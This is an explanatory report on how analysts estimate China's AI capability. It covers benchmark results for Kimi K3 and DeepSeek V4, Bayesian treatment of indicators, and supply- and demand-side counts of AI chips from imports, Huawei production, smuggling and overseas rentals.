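# How chips, data centers, models, researchers and patents are used to estimate a rival nation's AI capability

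## What counts as evidence of a rival's AI capability

Governments try to judge how strong other countries are in artificial intelligence (AI) because this affects trade policy, military planning and decisions about how fast to develop the technology at home. They cannot inspect a rival's best work, so they rely on evidence visible from outside: customs records of chip shipments, satellite images of data centers, scores on standard tests, released models, the careers of researchers, scientific papers and patents. An *indicator* is anything observable that an analyst uses to estimate a capability outsiders cannot observe directly.

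Indicators of capability can give different pictures of the same model. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a language model named Kimi K3. American officials and company leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind the *frontier*, meaning the most capable models at a given time. On July 17, Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this gap might have collapsed, reporting that K3 had finished above Opus 4.8, the flagship of the US company Anthropic until June, in a public ranking of models by the website Arena. A week later, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack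 on a company network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. Both results can be right, because a model can write good answers and still be mediocre at breaking into computers. Neither result shows how many copies of K3 Moonshot could run or who in China would use them.

### Three meanings of capability

"AI capability" covers at least three things: a country's best model, the computing power to run such models at scale, and how its economy and armed forces use them.

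A developer produces a model by *training* it, adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights until the model performs well on a large amount of data. For some purposes, a model's quality is nearly all that matters. For example, an intelligence service that wants to break into a few well-defended networks needs an excellent model and a modest number of copies.

Other purposes require running many copies of a model at once. Running a finished model to answer requests is called *inference*, and each request occupies chips for a while. *Compute*, the computing power available for training and inference, therefore limits how many people a country can serve or how many automated programmers it can run. A country could have a model as good as the world's best but only enough chips to run a tenth as many copies as the leading country.

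A country's use of AI is separate evidence from its ability to build models, because it can adopt models developed elsewhere. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its weights. A country with excellent models can also be slow to adopt them. In its AI strategy of July 2025, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government said that the bottleneck in its own economy was slow adoption, above all in large, established organizations. Under the plan, the intelligence agencies are to collect intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" and, separately, to work with the Pentagon to compare how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools.

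Estimates of China's AI capability depend heavily on what "capability" means. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they want to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology. His earlier Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese developers as competing in efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. An essay in the journal American Affairs adds that Americans usually count frontier benchmarks, data centers and the years left until AGI, and rarely measure their own country by the categories that China emphasizes. If this is right,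 comparing the two countries' best models measures China in the area it has prioritized least. That comparison is still the right one for anyone who worries about what a single very capable model could do.

Each of the usual indicators bears on one of these meanings more than on the others. Counts of chips and data centers are mainly evidence about compute. Benchmark scores and released models are evidence about the best model, or at least the best public one. Surveys of businesses and the revenue of AI companies are mainly evidence about use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by an independent research group, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Researchers, papers and patents fit less neatly, because they bear on the models a country may build some years from now and only loosely on the ones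 it has.

### Inputs, outputs, stocks and flows

Chips, money and researchers are inputs to AI development, while models, test results and sales are outputs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for Congress, makes nearly the same distinction in its May 2026 assessment framework, *Artificial Intelligence*. Its "drivers" are conditions that cause or enable an outcome, such as investment in research. Its "signals", such as publications or the share of businesses that use AI, describe progress toward that outcome. One fact can be both. GAO's example is the number of AI researchers, which is a driver of research and a signal of the state of the workforce.

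An analyst who estimates capability from inputs has to guess how efficiently the rival uses them. Outputs don't require that guess, but they arrive late, and the rival chooses which ones to reveal. A released model therefore shows only the minimum the country can do. Inputs suggest an upper limit, since developers can't train a model with more compute than they can obtain, but that limit rises if the rival finds a more efficient training method or rents chips abroad. If a government kept its best model secret, analysts would have only inputs as evidence of it.

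The inputs that are easiest to count are not necessarily the most important. GAO surveyed 57 experts on which factors matter most to a nation's ability to develop AI. The experts put research first by a wide margin and data second, and an outsider can't count either of them the way one counts chips.

Estimates of compute often use two units. A *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation, and analysts describe the size of a training run by its total number of FLOPs. An *H100-equivalent* (H100e) expresses any AI chip as a multiple of one H100, a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia, based on peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip half as fast by that measure counts as 0.5 H100e. Analysts can use this unit to add up different kinds of chips, but it leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

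A total in H100e may be a *stock*, everything a country has accumulated, or a *flow*, what it adds in a year, and confusing the two can lead to serious errors. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, against 72% in the United States. It also estimates that Huawei, a Chinese technology company that competes with Nvidia in chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. These estimates can both be true because the 10% is a stock that includes several years of foreign chips, while the 4% compares two companies' output in one year. The stock is the better guide to what China can do today. The flow matters more for estimating where China will stand in a few years, particularly if it can no longer get foreign chips.

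### Noise and manipulation

An indicator can mislead because it is noisy or because the rival has influenced it, and these problems have different remedies. Kimi K3's overall cyber score, for example, is noisy because UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate it from one benchmark of 41 tasks, while other models' scores drew on many more. K3's score therefore had a wider margin of error, which more tests would narrow.

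The choice of tests changed the estimate for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that its developer, DeepSeek, chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it on a suite that included non-public tasks and found it closer to a US model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek need not have misreported anything, and CAISI got the same result when it reran one of the company's published benchmarks. More benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek could have made the estimate more precise but just as flattering. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it could not have picked tests after seeing the scores to make the model look bad, but that does not show that the suite covers the right skills.

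### How far an observation should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a rival has a hidden frontier model at 20%. The analyst then learns that a large data center has drawn full power for months, but no company sells any service from it. How much should this evidence change the estimate?

That depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the rival has the model, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival does not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when one works in odds:

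odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A 20% probability that a hidden model exists means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If a sign would appear in 60% of cases where a hidden model exists and 6% of cases where none does, the ratio is 10. Seeing the sign raises the odds to 2.5, and the probability becomes 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.

Now suppose the rival knows what the analyst is watching. A government with no hidden model could run a building full of chips on meaningless work to seem stronger than it is. If such staging raises the chance of seeing the sign when there is no hidden model from 6% to 50%, the ratio drops to 1.2, the odds become 0.3 and the probability becomes 23%. The analyst then learns almost nothing from the same satellite image and power readings.

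Concealment lowers the ratio by making the sign less likely to appear when the rival does have the model. If nobody stages anything, but the rival hides its model so well that the sign appears in only 7.2% of such cases, the ratio is again 1.2. Concealment also makes an empty search less informative. Finding nothing would have lowered the 20% estimate to about 10% without concealment, but with this much concealment it leaves the estimate at just under 20%.

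These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for real data centers, so analysts have to rely on judgment. The arithmetic is still useful because analysts must consider how often a weak rival would produce the same sign. Weak countries also publish ambitious national AI plans, for example, so such a plan is less impressive than it sounds. The ratio also depends on the question. A large number of imported chips may be strong evidence about how many users a country can serve but weak evidence about whether it has a secret model, since it might have bought the same chips whether or not it had one.

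### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) he asked how states form beliefs about one another when each has reasons to mislead. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, a survey of that work from 2000, explains the distinction at its center. *Signals* are messages that an actor can send "on the cheap", whether or not they are true. *Indices* are facts that seem too costly to fake, or too closely bound up with what the actor is. Later scholars speak of cheap talk and costly signals. (GAO's "signals" of progress are something else, and some of them would be indices in Jervis's terms.)

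In AI, a minister's production target and a company's announcement that it has caught up with its American competitors are both signals. A strong and a weak developer can issue the same press release, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An open-weight model that outsiders can run themselves is much closer to an index, because a developer cannot release a better model than it has. However, the developer may have trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as *distillation*, in which case the model's performance is real but overstates what the developer could have achieved alone.

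Statements of aims are signals too. Chinese officials who say their goal is the wide use of AI may well be sincere, but a government quietly pursuing AGI would have good reason to say the same. Chan's account is more persuasive where it rests on what Chinese companies build and sell.

Jervis also warned that states can manipulate indices. An index works only as long as observers believe it is hard to fake, and that belief makes faking it worthwhile. Once a rival learns that foreign analysts count cooling units on data center roofs, it has a reason to hide them or put them on display. A state may also want to look weaker than it is. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* describes how China concealed its entry into the Korean War in 1950 to gain surprise, giving up the chance to deter its enemy.

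The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organizational interests and practices affect which indicators people find credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies can reach different conclusions about the same adversary. She studied judgments of intentions, but judgments of capability are probably affected too, since many of the organizations that make them specialize in one kind of evidence.

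### Who makes the estimates

Most of the US government's published tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department also administers the export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it needs to know how many chips China can make itself. The intelligence agencies work largely in secret. GAO provides a method for choosing and weighing indicators but does not rank countries.

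Outside government, Epoch AI publishes many of the most detailed estimates of chips, data centers and model performance. Stanford's annual AI Index reports figures on papers, notable models and investment. Think tanks such as Brookings interpret the evidence, and the Atlantic Council has proposed baseline indicators for US competitiveness.

Few of these bodies are neutral. The strategy that directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models also directs it to look for Communist Party talking points in them, and the White House declares on its page for *America's AI Action Plan* that the United States leads the world in data center construction, computing hardware and models. An official American finding that a Chinese model lags is therefore roughly what one would expect whether the lag was large or small. Findings that favor Chinese models deserve more weight, because an agency bent on belittling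 those models would be unlikely to publish them. In 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in both cost and performance. A year later, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

The United States and China are the main case because they are far ahead of every other country in AI. By Epoch AI's estimate, they have together received more than four-fifths of the AI compute added since 2022. Most of the public evidence is American and other outside estimates of China. A Chinese analyst studying the United States has the same kinds of indicators but can see less in some respects. For example, when UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested versions of the American models with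 the safeguards switched off to measure the most those models could do, but the versions sold to the public have the safeguards on.

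## Counting a country's AI chips

Analysts estimate how many AI chips a country has by adding up those it bought legally abroad, those smuggled in and those its own companies made. Some also add the chips its companies rent in other countries. Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales to investors.

### Legal imports

Nvidia reports every quarter how much it earned from computing products for data centers, but rarely how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing the reported revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors, and then dividing each model's revenue by an estimated average price. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips. Epoch puts the price at $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, which implies that Nvidia sold between 354,000 and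 460,000 of them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These errors are small for this field, but Huang's figures left out China, so they don't test the Chinese part of the estimate.

US export controls have made some Chinese purchases easier to count. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip. Nvidia sold it worldwide, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. The October 2022 controls restricted chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower connections. A year later the US government banned those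 too and set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, and sold it until the government stopped exports in April 2025. The A800, H800 and H20 were all made for the Chinese market, so analysts can count nearly every one sold as a Chinese purchase.

The newsletter ChinaTalk added up these sales in April 2026, mostly from Epoch's data. The figures below are rounded and come from the first part of its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

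| Chip | Period of legal sale to China | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | various | 35,500 | 0.62 | 22,000 |

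The total is about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of that uncertainty comes from the A100.

### The H200 in late 2026

ChinaTalk left out the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory that counts as about one H100e, because orders for it were still uncertain. President Trump had agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing export applications case by case. Researchers first estimated how many chips the new rule would allow. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that China could acquire the computing power of nearly 900,000 H200s, or of 2.3 million if the administration approved every newly eligible chip. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated up to one million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make itself that year.

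Actual deliveries were far smaller, because China's government restricted them as well. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described them as negligible, even though more Chinese buyers had obtained US licenses. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) then cited two people familiar with the matter, who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Those H200s would add more computing power than all the chips in the table.

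On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia left them out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

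These numbers are hard to reconcile. Epoch estimates that the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 was about $25,600. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 94,000 chips, while a stockpile of 600,000 would be worth about $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, other companies may have shipped some of them, or the stockpile figure may be wrong. The number of chips that reached the mainland is probably smaller than both figures, since Reuters found that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An analyst who adds H200s to China's total could therefore choose anything from tens of thousands to more than 600,000, depending largely on whether they count chips in a Hong Kong warehouse.

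### Domestic production

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, under the name Ascend, but does not disclose how many. One way to estimate the number is to start from the factory. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a round silicon wafer, and some of them have defects. The *yield* is the share that work. The number of finished chips is then:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

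In a simple model with evenly scattered defects, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 6.65 square centimeters each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 4. With an invented defect density of 0.2, the yield would be 26% for the larger die and 45% for the smaller one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei reduced the die size to raise the yield, because it now relies more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with a less mature process. If the defect density were 0.4, the yield of the smaller die would fall to 20%, so an analyst who guessed the wrong density could easily be off by a factor of two.

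Epoch's estimate for 2026 starts from memory instead. AI chips need fast access to data, which most of them get from *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. China makes little HBM, so its supply limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch matches each type of chip with a source of memory:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, a version that uses slower memory, which Chinese factories can make in large numbers
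- 430,000 of the older 910C, with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled from Samsung or that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT, a version of the new chip with HBM made in China
- 80,000 more of the 950DT, with smuggled HBM.

Together these make 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips totaling 23 million H100e, which gives the figure of less than 4%. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average almost seven times as powerful on paper. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share is at most 6%.

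The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This supports Epoch's estimate less than it seems to, because Epoch took the largest item in its list, the 750,000 950PRs, from a press report about Huawei's plans. If Huawei exaggerated its plans to journalists, both figures would be too high.

Earlier estimates of Huawei's output turned out to be low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed a deliberately generous 800,000, "double the highest public estimates". Epoch's ordinary estimate for 2025 is now 800,000. Estimates of Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's have changed much less, because Nvidia's output is so large that doubling Huawei's moves the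 share by only a few percentage points. The Council's generous assumptions put the share at 5% for 2025 and 4% for 2026, close to Epoch's result.

Much of what analysts count as Chinese production also contains foreign parts. When specialists took apart a 910C, they found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's past shipments are therefore good evidence of how many chips China has, but they overstate how many its factories could produce without foreign parts.

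Smaller Chinese chipmakers are better documented. Cambricon's annual report, for example, states how many units it made and sold, though it combines all its products. Companies seeking a stock exchange listing must publish a prospectus, which can reveal revenue and shipments. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of these, followed by Alibaba's chip company T-Head with 70,500 and Cambricon with 44,000. The total omits a few companies that have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because ChinaTalk could not find the chips' specifications.

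### Following chips through customs

Analysts can also use customs records to trace where chips go. Companies in Taiwan do the last stage of production, called packaging, for nearly all advanced AI chips, so an analyst can start with Taiwan's exports and follow them from country to country. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a database that uses customs records in this way and adds China's domestic production. The shares of compute given earlier, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, come from this database.

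China's share is higher if one counts chips instead of computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the database, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, so the average AI chip in China is a little more than half as powerful as the world average. The article also reports that the US accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, so the American lead in new chips was growing.

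The weakness of this method is that AI chips have no customs code of their own. Most international trade data use six-digit product codes, which combine AI products with others (Federal Reserve, 2026). The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods contains roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon to advanced servers, and many of the goods in them have nothing to do with AI. Most AI chips cross borders inside servers, and the code for servers also covers the ordinary machines that run websites and company databases.

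Prices help to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, divided the value of server shipments to China from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units. The average was $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. If, hypothetically, an AI server cost $400,000 and an ordinary one $10,000, a shipment with an average value of $205,000 would be half AI servers. The calculation works well when the average is very high or very low, but in between, the result depends on the prices the analyst assumes.

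Different countries may also record the same trade differently. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia and China lists it as an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China, partly for this reason. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could explain such a gap, but an analyst estimating national shares has to decide which country's figures to use. A chip that leaves a country undeclared is still counted in that country's total.

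### The supply-side count

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute has four parts.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

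More than half of the total comes from smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk could only estimate these by simulation, using scattered reports about smuggling cases and overseas data centers. Legal imports, the best-documented category, make up about a sixth of the total.

The overall range is almost exactly the sum of the four low ends, 1.75 million, to the sum of the four high ends, 4.8 million. Adding them this way is right if all four estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The best range is probably between these two, because some errors are likely to share a cause. For example, if Chinese companies' demand for foreign chips was greater than ChinaTalk assumed, its figures for smuggled and rented chips would probably both be too low. Neither range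 includes sources that ChinaTalk missed or subtracts chips that have burned out, although burnout matters less because most of the chips are recent.

### The demand-side count

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino worked from demand, estimating how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. Corvino estimated that serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running all the time. Business use is the largest item, at 50,000, and rests on a guess that Chinese companies use AI about 40% as much as American ones. Corvino was least sure of the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses. About 300 million casual users of chatbots and AI features need only around 1,000 in total.

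*Utilization* is the share of installed computing power that is doing work at a given moment. Corvino assumed 55% for chips that serve users, since demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for busy periods:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

To estimate training needs, Corvino started with the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised them by half, reasoning that Chinese companies have reasons to understate their use. Adding estimates for other developers and for experiments brought the total to 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips are active for four months a year at 80% utilization, each provides 2,336 hours, so China would need about 128,000 of them. Adding the chips needed to serve users brings the total to about 558,000.

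The final step allows for chips that are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Corvino assumed that 20% of China's whole fleet is at work at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The result matches the supply-side total, and ChinaTalk's two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the 20% is a rough guess, and Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, an even wider range than the supply count's. The two methods would therefore have agreed within their margins of error if China had 2 million or 4.5 million H100e, so the match only weakly confirms the 2.8 million figure.

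The final division also counts idle chips twice. Corvino defines fleet utilization as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes serving chips that are idle at night and training chips that are idle between runs. The calculation should divide only the chips at work, which are 237,000 for serving users and, on average over the year, about 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's 2.8 million. Corvino's figure would be correct if 20% meant the share of chips in regular service, busy or not, but then four-fifths of China's chips would be in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service, which is hard to believe of companies that are short of computing power.

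### How the unit distorts the total

All these totals use H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure peak arithmetic speed and can be misleading. For example, the H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk notes that it is arguably better than an H100 at running models for users.

A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every piece. The speed of decode therefore depends mainly on *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100.

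Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise China's legal imports from about 460,000 to 1.7 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 to 4.1 million. The higher total would overstate what China can do in training, where arithmetic speed matters more, but it may well be a better estimate of how many users China can serve.

The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia also depends on the measure. Nvidia's B300 chip does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per second as the Ascend 950, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Epoch's estimate that Huawei will make less than 4% of Nvidia's compute therefore probably overstates the gap in decoding. This comparison is based on hardware specifications and doesn't account for how well each company's software uses its chips.

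By contrast, the H100e unit overstates the H800's value for training. The H800 counts as a full H100e because the unit ignores connections between chips, which Nvidia slowed on the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly during a large training run, so slower connections can leave them idle. A single total can't correct for both chips, so an analyst needs at least one estimate for training and another for serving users.

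### Owned, located or accessible

Estimates of China's compute also differ because some count the chips that Chinese companies own, some count the chips located in China, and some count the chips that Chinese companies can use.

| Chips | Owned by a Chinese company? | In mainland China? | Usable by Chinese companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled servers in a Shanghai data center | Yes | Yes | Yes |
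| A Chinese company's own servers in Malaysia | Yes | No | Yes |
| An American company's servers in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese one | No | No | Yes |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong | Unclear | No | Not yet |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by who owns them, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. Epoch's customs database covers where chips are located. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million includes rented chips, so it is an estimate of how many chips Chinese companies can use.

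Allowing for this brings the estimates closer together. ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch then estimated for the whole world, well above the 10% in the customs database. Excluding rented chips lowers ChinaTalk's figure to 1.8 million, or 9%. Epoch's higher estimate of smuggling is 660,000 H100e through 2025, which it describes as roughly a third of China's compute. This implies a total of about 2 million, and replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch's gives the same total. However, these estimates share much of their data, particularly on legal sales and Huawei, so an error in Epoch's figures would affect all of them.

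Shares of accessible compute can also add up to more than 100%, because an American company could rent the chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents now. A change in the law can alter these shares without moving any chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, Rhodium expects the American advantage to peak at 7 to 1 in 2027. If Washington strictly enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, the ratio that year would be 12 to 1. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese AI developers renting American chips in overseas data centers. On ChinaTalk's numbers, full enforcement could cut China's accessible total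 by as much as a million H100e without changing the number of chips in China.

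## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

Smuggled chips and rented chips are the least certain parts of any count of China's compute. Smugglers falsify records to avoid prosecution. Chinese companies that rented chips abroad mostly broke no law before November 2026, but neither they nor their suppliers had to report how much they rented.

### Estimating smuggling from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of how much compute smugglers moved into China through the end of 2025. It counts smuggled chips at two steps. The first is *diversion*, when someone redirects legally sold chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them, which mostly happens outside China. The second is resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can look for customers fairly openly. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps,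 so the two counts should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate begins with twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, the smallest of which involved a college student and six chips. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer (141,000 H100e), and the other involves Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore (111,000). The model then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scales it up to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected:

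smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is true and reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch assumed that China received between half and all of the alleged servers in the Super Micro case, and between none and all of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100e. Epoch assumed that reports in general are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. Dividing by its median detection rate of 25% gives roughly 610,000. Epoch also ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. This gave a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

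Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). In the rough calculation above, a rate of 80% would give 190,000 H100e and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch chose its median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites rates of 25% and 33%. It expects investigators to find a larger share of smuggled chips than of goods in some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

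A single detection rate works poorly when one case makes up half of the known total. Before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case in March 2026, the same 25% rate would have given a rough estimate of 270,000 instead of 610,000. The indictment also raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, because it increased the minimum amount of smuggling that ChinaTalk's simulation allowed.

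### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor and one of the three people charged in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8. Prosecutors had charged the three with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that a former sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

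Sun's plea is strong evidence that diversion took place, but it does not establish how much was diverted. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI used a higher figure because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers ordered by a go-between company went there. If only the $510 million worth arrived, the case would account for about 29,000 H100e instead of 141,000.

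The case also shows how smugglers can defeat an inspection. According to the indictment, Sun helped stage dummy servers in December 2025 for a US official checking on equipment that was already in China. Members of the group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the dummies. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents for server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) repeats a report that the nine include an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees.

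The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The estimate of 111,000 H100e is based on the other 50,000, which could be in China, in storage or with a legal buyer elsewhere. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the US government began investigating in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, but confirmed the investigation only on November 16, 2026. The government's statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore has been looking into possible false declarations since February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

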